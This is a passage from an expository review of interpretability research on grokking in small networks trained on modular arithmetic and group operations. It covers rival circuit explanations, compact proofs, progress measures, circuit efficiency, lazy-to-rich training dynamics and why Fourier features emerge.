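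They also found that a better explanation tends to produce a better bound. When proofs replaced the attention scores with one pattern, the bound was generally higher for networks where that pattern was more dominant. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, however researchers arrived at it, and cites a 2025 study by Jaburi and others as a further application.

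### Groups and the permutations of three objects

A dispute over networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements, was a harder test for compact proofs. Three objects A, B and C in a row have six permutations. One leaves everything in place, three swap two of the objects, and two are cycles that move every object. Doing one permutation after another always gives one of the same six, but the order can change the result. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB.

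These six permutations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. The rule must be associative, one member (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo p also form a group under addition.

A representation assigns a square matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrix for n can be a rotation by the angle w_k n, whose entries are the cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues found. For the three objects, if A, B and C are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each cycle rotates the triangle by 120° and each swap reflects it, so a 2 × 2 matrix can represent each permutation. A simpler representation called the sign assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the other three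 permutations. Every finite group has a limited list of irreducible representations, which do not split into smaller ones. These correspond to the frequencies in modular addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used representations to extend the clock algorithm to any finite group. In their account, the embeddings contain the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), where ρ stands for the representation, and the hidden neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab). The network then gives candidate c the score

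$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the score is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), twice the clock algorithm's score at one frequency.

### Two explanations of the same networks

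Chughtai and colleagues examined a network with 128 hidden neurons that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which make 14,400 possible pairs. The network used two irreducible representations, the sign and a set of 4 × 4 matrices called the standard representation. Traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and the embeddings consisted almost entirely of entries from the same matrices.

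Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard representation of ab raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the loss of 4.79 from uniform guessing. Replacing the neurons with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers found the same pattern in transformers and in networks without attention, across seven groups.

Nanda and colleagues had gathered much the same kind of evidence for modular addition. But when Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the set-up for permutations of five and six objects in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), they found no sign that the hidden neurons multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded instead that the neurons detect cosets, such as the set of all permutations that put A in third place.

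A pair of neurons can do this for three objects. Suppose the first permutation moves A to place i and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 3. A then ends up in third place exactly when i = j. One neuron receives 2 − i from the first permutation and j − 2 from the second, and ReLU passes on the total, j − i, if it is positive. A partner neuron with the signs reversed passes on i − j. Both neurons output zero only when A ends up in third place. Otherwise, one of them is active and raises the logits of the permutations that put A elsewhere. Nine such pairs, one for each combination of object and place, are enough to identify the permutation.

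Stander and colleagues had good evidence for these sets. In the 228 networks they trained, the inputs to most neurons took nearly the same value for all permutations in a coset. They tested 128 networks on permutations of five objects by deleting the neurons without this property. Accuracy did not change in 126 of them and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two.

Stander and his co-authors also ran experiments based on how such neurons should work. Reversing the signs of the inputs from one permutation reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing them for both permutations left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron replace a pair, lowered the average loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

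### Why the usual tests did not settle it

The case of three objects shows why fitting the logits could not distinguish the two explanations. The table compares the trace of the triangle matrices with the number of objects each candidate puts in the right place.

| Candidate | Trace | Objects in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the three that differ from it by a swap | 0 | 1 |
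| Each of the two that differ from it by a cycle | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always one less than the number of matching places. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change a network's predictions or its loss, so a network that multiplies matrices can make exactly the same predictions as one that counts matching places. The same rule holds for the standard representation of five objects. Stander and colleagues prove more generally that, for the cosets they observed, the number of shared cosets is correlated with the trace.

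The analysis of the embeddings had the same weakness. Weights that are constant on cosets often contain only a few irreducible representations, so finding those representations does not show that the network multiplies their matrices. Ablation did not distinguish the two explanations either, because both involve much the same weights. Each team removed what was noise under its own explanation, and the network still worked.

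The experiments designed to confirm the coset account were also inconclusive. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network that they knew could not work the way Stander's team had described, and the results went in the same direction. A successful prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if it also succeeds on a network that the explanation doesn't fit.

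### What the proofs added

Wu and colleagues found further structure in the weights that connects the two accounts. In the triangle picture, each matrix moves the three corners onto one another. They call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, and for inputs x and y, the neurons together give candidate z the score

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^T\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^T\rho(x)\,v - v^T\rho(y)\,b'\big],$$

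where v is a fixed direction that all these neurons share. The sum includes every pair, so three corners need at least nine neurons.

The expression bᵀρ(x)v is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), which fits Chughtai's observations. It also has the same value for all permutations x that move a given corner onto b, and these permutations form a coset, which fits Stander's observations. Wu and co-authors prove that any function with both properties has this form. The two earlier teams each described individual weights correctly, but neither explained how the neurons work together. For example, knowing that a neuron's inputs cancel when A ends up in third place is not enough, because the network would make mistakes if they also nearly cancelled in many other cases.

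The new account also explains why some representations are more common than others. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set of the standard representation has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has ten vectors and needs 100.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and turned explanations into proofs. Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. In this network, as in the clock algorithm, a candidate's logit depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. The margin between the right answer's logit and the next highest is therefore the same for every pair of inputs, so running one pair is enough to find it. The program then calculates how far the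 real network's logits could be from the idealised ones. Wherever this distance is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from cosets | 0% | not given |

The 50.4% is an average, and the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the failures occurred because the direction v varied from neuron to neuron or because neurons for some of the pairs were missing. One of these problems affected 45 of the 100 networks, and the average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks, including those that Wu and his co-authors say they do not fully understand, had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had described.

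The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence against the coset account than it appears. Wu and colleagues wrote the program for this rival account themselves, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The account also leaves many weights unspecified, so the program had to assume the worst about all of them. Wu and colleagues say they could not get a useful bound from Chughtai's explanation either, because it does not specify how ReLU multiplies the matrices.

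They conclude that interventions are better at refuting an explanation, while proofs are better at confirming one. A failed intervention can count heavily against an explanation, but a successful one may support several rival explanations equally. A proof that gives a tight bound is strong evidence that the explanation has captured what makes the network accurate, but a loose bound may only mean that nobody has found a good proof yet.

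## Following the algorithm through training

The tests described so far use finished networks. Researchers can also run some of them on checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) to find out when the algorithm appears. Nanda and colleagues did this with their main network and found that the clock algorithm had formed well before test accuracy jumped.

### Two losses computed from checkpoints

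Nanda and colleagues turned two of their ablations into progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy still looks flat. They first read the key frequencies from the output weights of the finished network. For each checkpoint, they then run all 12,769 inputs, apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform to the logits, set some components to zero and reverse the transform. Each progress measure is the loss computed from the edited logits.

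To compute restricted loss, the analyst keeps only the constant term and the components that make up cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the key frequencies. This loss is low if the checkpoint can already add using the clock algorithm alone.

Excluded loss is the network's loss after removing only the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured it only on the training pairs. They expected memorised answers to be spread over all the frequencies, so that removing the five key ones would do little harm. But if the network relies on the clock algorithm, removing them ruins its answers even on pairs it has seen thousands of times. When excluded loss rises while training loss stays low, the network is coming to depend on the clock algorithm for its answers to the training pairs.

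They also tracked the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient of the Fourier components. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is near 0 here if all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 if a few dominate.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The main run divides into three phases, after which the network stays stable.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
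|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first phase, training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the ordinary losses hardly changed, but excluded loss rose, which shows that the network was changing how it answered the training pairs. The size of each key-frequency cosine in the logits also grew smoothly. The sum of squared weights fell during this phase and then dropped sharply during cleanup, when the Gini coefficients of the embedding and output weights rose steeply.

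The four networks on which Chan repeated the analysis went through the same phases. All five networks, including the main one, finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each.

### Why test accuracy jumps late

During circuit formation, the network contains both the growing clock algorithm and the memorised answers. Both contribute to the right answer on training pairs, but the memorised answers add noise to the logits on unseen pairs.

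Suppose the clock algorithm gives the right answer to an unseen pair a logit 5 higher than that of every wrong answer, and the memorised part adds random noise to each logit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the largest of the 112 amounts added to wrong answers will be about 10, and a wrong answer will usually have the highest logit. If the standard deviation falls to 1.5, the largest will be about 3.8, and the right answer will usually have the highest logit. The clock algorithm contributes the same amount in both cases, so accuracy can rise abruptly while the noise shrinks gradually.

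Restricted loss starts to fall earlier because it leaves out most of this noise. Nanda and colleagues also plotted restricted accuracy, and concluded from its early rise that the network could generalise before it had removed the noise. The accuracy plot is weaker evidence than the loss, because the Fourier transform mixes training pairs with unseen ones.

Suppose a network has only memorised its training pairs, so that the right answer's logit is 20 higher than the others on those pairs and the logits are random on the rest. About 34 of the 113 pairs with any given sum are training pairs, so averaging over all pairs with that sum leaves the right answer about 6 ahead. Keeping only the main network's five key frequencies reduces its lead over the best wrong answer to about 0.26. That could often be enough for a correct prediction, although the network has learned nothing about addition. The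 restricted loss would be about 4.2, not far below the 4.73 of uniform guessing, so a restricted loss close to zero is much harder to attribute to memorisation than correct predictions are.

### Limits of the two measures

The analyst can compute these losses only after training has finished, because the key frequencies come from the final network and differ from run to run. Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. The analyst still has to know beforehand that the network will use waves.

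The measures also do not predict when the jump will come. Restricted loss can fall for thousands of epochs beforehand. Nanda and colleagues know of no threshold at which generalisation must follow, and say they lack "a general notion of criticality".

### Measures for other operations

For many operations, nobody has worked out the algorithm, so an analyst doesn't know which components to keep or remove. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures that need only the current weights. It tests them on one-layer transformers with modulus 97, which has 48 distinct frequencies.

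Fourier Frequency Density is the share of cosine and sine components that are more than half as large as the largest of their kind. If five frequencies dominated both the cosines and the sines, the density would be 10/96, or about 0.10. Fourier Coefficient Ratio measures how evenly the weights use cosines and sines:

$$\mathrm{FCR} = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{k=1}^{48}\min\left(\frac{C_k}{S_k},\ \frac{S_k}{C_k}\right),$$

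where C_k and S_k are the sizes of the cosine and sine components at frequency k. A value near 1 means the two are balanced, and a low value means that one of them dominates.

The density fell and the ratio stayed high in the embeddings of networks that learned addition or subtraction. For multiplication, the density stayed at 1 and the ratio fell. Both measures fell for ab + b, which combines multiplication and addition. For a² + ab + b², the density did not change and the network never generalised.

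The multiplication network studied by Furuta and colleagues may have sparse structure despite its density of 1. The multiplication network in *The Discrete-Log Clock* had only four key frequencies, which appear once the numbers are in relabelled order. Furuta and colleagues transformed the weights in ordinary numerical order, which could hide a similar pattern.

The turning points of these measures roughly coincide with the rise in test accuracy, so the measures give less warning of it than excluded loss does. They also involve no ablation, so they cannot show that the network relies on these frequencies.

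### Circuit efficiency

Progress measures show when the clock algorithm takes over, but they don't explain why training replaces memorised answers that already fit the data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay causes the change. They use "circuit" to mean the part of a network that carries out a particular method, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

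Even at 100% training accuracy, the network can lower its loss by making the right answer's logit larger. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If the generalising circuit can produce the same logits with smaller weights, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one, which improves test performance.

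The delay arises because the generalising circuit is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which training adjusted only the strength of two fixed lookup tables: a generalising table that was right on every input, and a memorising table that was right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the test inputs. The simulation reproduced grokking when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn. When the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay. This shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that a real network meets them.

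Varma and colleagues leave open why the generalising circuit is learned more slowly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that its parts are useful only in combination. While every part is still rough, improving one of them hardly changes the loss, so the updates are small. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful, and progress speeds up.

### The critical amount of training data

The efficiency account also predicts that the more efficient solution depends on the size of the training set. Each new training pair is one more thing to memorise, whereas the clock algorithm already handles it. To use invented numbers, suppose that memorising needs 0.5 units of squared weight per pair and the clock algorithm needs 1,000 units in total. Memorising then needs less squared weight than the clock algorithm only when there are fewer than 2,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues call the size at which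 the two are equal the critical dataset size.

They tested memorisation and generalisation separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise, and others on so much data that more than 95% of the size of their logits came from the trigonometric components. The memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the training set grew, but the generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably between random starts, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

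Varma and colleagues then predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises perfectly goes back to memorising when the training set shrinks below the critical size. They trained networks on all pairs modulo 113 and then continued training on a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply to almost zero. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. They had predicted this too, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient.

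These networks lost their ability to generalise even though the researchers had only removed training examples. Ordinary forgetting typically happens while a network learns from new examples, so ungrokking is strong evidence that memorising and generalising circuits compete.

The evidence for the other effect, "semi-grokking", is weaker. Near the critical size, the two circuits might reach a balance in which test accuracy rises late but only partway. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended in this state. Test accuracy in one example reached 83%. However, other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would have done the same with more training.

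### What more data does

Nanda and colleagues varied the share of the 12,769 pairs used for training while keeping weight decay at 1.

| Share of pairs | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | about 1,277 or 2,554 | no generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30% to 50% | about 3,831 to 6,385 | delayed generalisation, sooner with more data |
| 60% or more | at least 7,661 | immediate generalisation |

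The networks all fitted their training data at about the same rate, so extra data shortened the delay by making them generalise sooner. The run with 20% of the pairs may have failed to generalise only because it was too short. Some of the networks in the semi-grokking experiment generalised from fewer pairs, but they trained for millions of epochs.

The delay disappears with unlimited data. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers and supplied new random examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. The network grokked when they limited it to 700 examples.

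The amount of data a network needs also depends on the modulus. With modulus 401, networks trained on 10% of the pairs (about 16,080) overfitted and never generalised, even though they had four times as many pairs as the main network. Networks trained on 20% generalised immediately.

A result with modulus 53 is harder to fit into the efficiency account. Networks trained on 30% of the pairs, about 843, never generalised with a weight decay of 1, but did with a weight decay of 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that so few pairs are easy to memorise, so stronger decay is needed to favour the general solution. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of weight decay should affect how long generalisation takes, but not which circuit the network ends up with. Both could be right about their own experiments if the networks with weaker decay just needed more time.

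### Shrinking the weights without losing the fit

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data perfectly. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, argues that once the network has memorised its data, training with weight decay moves it through these settings in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest.

His simplest example has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly. The weights start at (−1, 1) and quickly reach about (0, 2), where the model gets 1 + 1 right but answers 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line of perfect fits towards (1, 1), where the sum of their squares is smallest (2, compared with 4 at (0, 2)). At (1, 1), the model adds any two numbers correctly.

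The example also explains why weaker decay causes a longer delay. The training example fixes only the sum of the weights, so nothing except weight decay affects their difference. If λ is the strength of the decay and t is training time, then

$$w_2 - w_1 = 2e^{-2\lambda t},$$

so halving the decay doubles the time needed to reach any given difference.

Nanda and colleagues also found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking in their transformers. They report that grokking took 5,000 to 10,000 epochs with a decay of 1. They give about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for a decay of 3, which contradicts that finding, so they probably swapped the two numbers. If so, multiplying the decay by the number of epochs gives about 6,000 for a decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 for a decay of 1, and 9,000 for a decay of 3. The delay would then be roughly inversely proportional to the decay, as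 in the two-weight model.

Musat extends the idea to larger networks with a proof. Very close to the set of weights that fit the training data perfectly, the loss pushes the weights almost straight towards the set, so only weight decay moves them along it. The proof assumes squared-error loss, a smooth network and vanishingly small weight decay and learning rate. Nanda's transformer meets none of these conditions exactly. Its loss also never reaches zero, because larger logits always reduce it a little further.

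Musat also simulated modular addition with modulus 37. At every step, the simulation set the output weights to fit the training pairs exactly, so the training loss was zero from the start. Only the embedding followed an approximate formula for norm reduction. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, by which time the embedding contained circles. Reducing the weights can produce both the delay and the circles without a separate period of memorisation, at least in this simplified network.

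### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give an explanation that does not depend on weight decay. Early in training, a network may fit its data while its weights w stay close to their starting values w₀. Its output is then approximately

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

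The gradient in this formula measures how the output responds to each weight at the start of training. These responses act as a fixed set of features of the input x, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output. Researchers call this lazy training. With enough weights, the network can fit the training data, but it will generalise well only if its random initial features happen to suit the task. In rich training, the features themselves change. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network fits its data lazily and learns useful features later.

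They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the network can fit the training data before its features have changed much. Larger values of α produced longer delays, and small values removed the delay. They report that changing α alone also eliminated grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues used.

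The theory also explains why grokking needs an intermediate amount of data. Kumar and colleagues analysed a network that learns a quadratic function of D input values. It needs on the order of D² examples if its features are fixed, or about 10,000 when D is 100, but a number roughly proportional to D if it can learn features. Between these amounts, the network can generalise only after it has learned better features than its initial ones.

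An experiment by Furuta and colleagues fits this account, although they designed it to study transfer between tasks. They took the embedding of a network that had learned addition and froze it inside a new network. With these useful features in place, the new network learned 2a + b modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs, whereas networks trained from scratch needed 50%. But networks with frozen random embeddings also learned simple operations, so the useful features need not be in the embedding.

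*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, a 2025 position paper, concludes that grokking is a special case of poor initialisation. It recommends starting with smaller weights, scaling down the output or scaling up the target values, so that the network learns features from the start.

### Comparing the explanations

The explanations overlap, and *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, combines them into a two-stage process. Training first converges quickly to the solution associated with lazy training. It then moves slowly through solutions that fit the data while the weights shrink, and ends at one associated with learned features. In this account, the first solution generalises badly because training is lazy at that stage, and weight decay then moves the network away from it.

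Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while the overall size of its weights increased, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink overall. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their own explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has some other built-in preference for efficient circuits, which weight decay reinforces.

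Ungrokking, however, is hard to explain by late feature learning alone, which gives no obvious reason why a network should abandon useful features it has already learned when the training set shrinks. Efficiency can explain this, because memorising a small set requires smaller weights. For networks trained with weight decay, the evidence therefore favours competition between circuits, while the experiments with α show that the speed of feature learning controls the delay.

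Changing α does not show how much each process contributes to the delay in Nanda's original network, because both can operate in the same run. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear.

### Training without weight decay

When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay, their network did not grok. Its excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the clock algorithm never began to form. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, every run grokked at two of the three dropout rates they tried. L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, never produced grokking. They concluded that these networks need some form of regularisation to grok, but not weight decay in particular.

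*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) traces such failures to floating-point error, the rounding that occurs because computers store numbers with limited precision. Rounding in the softmax can stop learning. If a wrong answer's logit is g below the right one, softmax adds e^(−g) to 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to exactly 1 once g is above about 16.6. When this happens for every wrong answer, the computed probability of the right answer is 1 and the loss is zero, so the update no longer pushes the right answer's logit up.

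Without weight decay, the logits can grow past this limit before the network has learned to generalise. Using 64-bit arithmetic only raises the limit to about 37. If this explanation is right, weight decay may matter partly because it keeps the calculation accurate enough for learning to continue.

The network that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay used squared error, which avoids this source of rounding because it does not involve softmax. Its success fits the explanation by Prieto and colleagues, although its architecture also differed from that of Nanda's transformer. Power and colleagues had already observed grokking without weight decay in their long run on modular division. The failure in 2023 therefore seems specific to one training recipe.

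### Rounding errors and the optimiser

Precision affects regularised networks as well. When Nanda and colleagues reduced the precision of the loss calculation, many gradients rounded to zero and a one-layer transformer showed "slingshots", sudden bursts of instability. They suspect the cause is how adaptive optimisers, such as AdamW, handle gradients of very different sizes. These optimisers adjust the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients.

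In 2022 Vimal Thilak and colleagues proposed that slingshots cause grokking, but grokking also occurs without them. Kumar and colleagues observed it in their quadratic task with plain gradient descent, which is not adaptive, and many of Nanda's one-layer transformers grokked with AdamW without any slingshots. Slingshots may still help when there is no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that in such runs they substitute for regularisation and favour the simpler, generalising solution.

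## Why training produces sinusoids

Weight decay and late feature learning may explain why a network abandons its memorised answers, but they don't explain why sines and cosines replace them. This raises two separate questions: whether sinusoidal weights are a better solution than others that also add correctly, and whether gradient descent will reach that solution from a random start. Researchers have proved results about both, mostly for networks much simpler than Nanda's transformer.

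### What a shift does to a wave

If a increases by 1, the right answer also increases by 1, modulo p. Each row of the addition table is therefore the row above it, shifted by one place. When an input shifts by any amount, a network that adds correctly has to shift its answer by the same amount.

Waves make this easy. The identity for the cosine of a sum gives

$$\cos(w_k(n+1)) = \cos w_k\cos(w_k n) - \sin w_k\sin(w_k n).$$

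The shifted wave is a mixture of the cosine and sine of the same frequency, in proportions that are the same for every n. A network that stores the cosine and sine values can represent any shift by rotating them, without using other frequencies. By contrast, shifting the list 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, whose only nonzero entry is in a different position from the original's.

The sinusoids also follow from the shift. Suppose a shift only multiplies a list by a constant, so that q(n + 1) = ωq(n). After p shifts the list is back where it started, so ω^p = 1. For odd p, the only real solution is ω = 1, which gives a constant list. The complex solutions give the lists e^(2πikn/p), whose real and imaginary parts are the cosine and sine of frequency k.

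A network can solve the task without sharing this symmetry. If we shift the weights for a and the output weights of any correct network by one place, the new network also adds correctly, with weights of the same size. This holds whether the network works as a lookup table or a clock. Symmetry explains why waves are convenient, but we need another reason why a network would learn them rather than another solution.

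### A network built from a formula

Andrey Gromov's explicit weights in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) show exactly what a network of waves needs in order to add. His network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. A neuron of frequency k has the input weights cos(w_k a + φ₁) and cos(w_k b + φ₂), and the output weight cos(w_k c + φ₃) for candidate c. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces a constant and four waves, which depend on 2a, 2b, a + b and a − b. Multiplying the a + b wave by the output weight gives, among other terms,

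$$\tfrac12\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3\big).$$

This term is the clock algorithm's score if the phases satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. Every other term still contains a phase that varies from neuron to neuron. If φ₁ and φ₂ are random, these other terms mostly cancel when the network sums over its neurons, while the clock terms add up.

With 100 neurons spread over all the frequencies, the wanted terms add 50 to the right answer's logit, and the leftovers typically change each logit by about 10. With 400 neurons, the figures are 200 and 20. The extra neurons repeat the same frequencies at different phases, which makes the answer more reliable.

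Gromov also trained networks of this type with modulus 97. After training, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was close to zero, especially with AdamW, and the leftover terms cancelled better than they would with random phases. These networks grokked with plain gradient descent and squared error, without regularisation.

The formula also works for operations such as a² + b², if the waves are functions of a² and b² instead of a and b. The input weights then look irregular when plotted in order of a or b, although they are still waves in a² and b². Gromov could not find a formula for multiplication, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* later described a suitable relabelling for it.

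### The solution with the largest margin

Many other sets of weights add correctly. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which of them make the smallest margin over all input pairs as large as possible. Scaling up the weights would increase the margin of any accurate network, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size.

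An earlier theorem by Wei and others connects margin to training. For weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty on weight size, the margin relative to weight size approaches its largest possible value as the penalty becomes very weak.

Morwani and colleagues proved that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every maximum-margin solution has at least one neuron for each available frequency, and each neuron uses a single frequency in its input and output weights. For p = 113, the theorem applies to networks with at least 448 neurons, and there are 56 frequencies.

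A short calculation explains the first property. If a neuron's input weights are u_a and v_b and its output weight is w_c, it adds (u_a + v_b)²w_c to the logit of candidate c. Expanding the square gives u_a², v_b² and 2u_a v_b. For a fixed a, the right answer runs through every candidate as b varies, so the u_a² term does not favour the right answer on average. The same is true of v_b². Only the product 2u_a v_b helps, and its average benefit is proportional to

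$$\sum_k A_k B_k C_k\cos(\varphi_{1,k}+\varphi_{2,k}-\varphi_{3,k}),$$

where A_k, B_k and C_k are the sizes of the frequency-k waves in the three sets of weights. The benefit is greatest when the phases satisfy Gromov's condition. A frequency that is missing from any of the three sets contributes nothing.

Suppose a neuron's three waves all have size 1 at a single frequency, so that their product is 1. Splitting the same total of squared weights equally between two frequencies reduces each wave's size to 0.707. The product at each frequency is then 0.354, and the two products add up to 0.707. Mixing two frequencies in one neuron therefore gives almost 30% less benefit than using one.

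The second property follows because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the earlier example with p = 7, a network that used only frequency 1, at three times its normal strength, would put the right answer 3.5 ahead of the wrong answers on average, but only 1.13 ahead of the highest-scoring one. Using frequencies 1, 2 and 3 at normal strength gives the same average lead, but puts every wrong answer exactly 3.5 behind. Spreading the strength over all frequencies therefore gives the largest margin.

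### The assumptions behind the margin theorem

The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer, no biases and neurons that square their inputs. The training set contains every pair, so the theorem does not cover generalisation to unseen sums. It also identifies the best solution but not how training might reach it.

The measure of weight size is unusual too. Morwani and colleagues used the L₂,₃ norm,

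$$\|\theta\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_i \|\omega_i\|^3\Big)^{1/3},$$

where ‖ωᵢ‖ is the length of the list of all the weights of neuron i. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares instead of cubes. The cube suits this network because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by 8. Two identical neurons of length 1 produce the same output as one neuron of length 1.26, and the sum of cubes is 2 in both cases. The sum of squares would be 2 for the pair but only 1.59 for the single neuron. Ordinary weight decay would therefore favour fewer, larger neurons, which the chosen norm does not.

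In their experiments, a network trained with squaring neurons and this norm approached the largest possible margin. A ReLU network trained on addition modulo 71 with an ordinary squared penalty also learned one frequency per neuron, although the theorem does not cover this case. They also constructed weights that add correctly using many frequencies per neuron, but these have a smaller margin.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to sums of k numbers. Its neurons raise their input to the power k, and the norm uses the power k + 1. Each neuron in the best solution again has one frequency, and its k input phases add up to its output phase. The construction needs 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons, so each additional input quadruples the number. Four inputs and modulus 47 require 2,944 neurons, and a trained network of that size used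 all 23 frequencies.

### What trained neurons have in common

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by Jianliang He and colleagues (2026), examines how training reaches such a solution. Their main network has one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and learns addition modulo 23 from all 529 input pairs. It uses the same weights for both inputs, so each neuron has one input phase φ and one output phase ψ.

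After training, the network's single-frequency neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, as Yip and colleagues had found, which is Gromov's condition with φ₁ = φ₂. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, and the waves had similar amplitudes in all neurons.

The even spread cancels the unwanted waves. If the neurons square their inputs, a neuron with ψ = 2φ adds to the logit of candidate c an amount proportional to

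$$\cos^2\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big[\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(w_k c+2\phi) + \cos(w_k(a+b+c)+4\phi)\Big].$$

Only the first term in the brackets is useful, and it is the same for every phase. Three neurons with phases 0°, 120° and 240° are enough to cancel the other two terms, because doubling or quadrupling these angles still leaves them evenly spaced. Four neurons spaced 90° apart do not cancel the last term, because 4φ is a whole number of turns for all of them.

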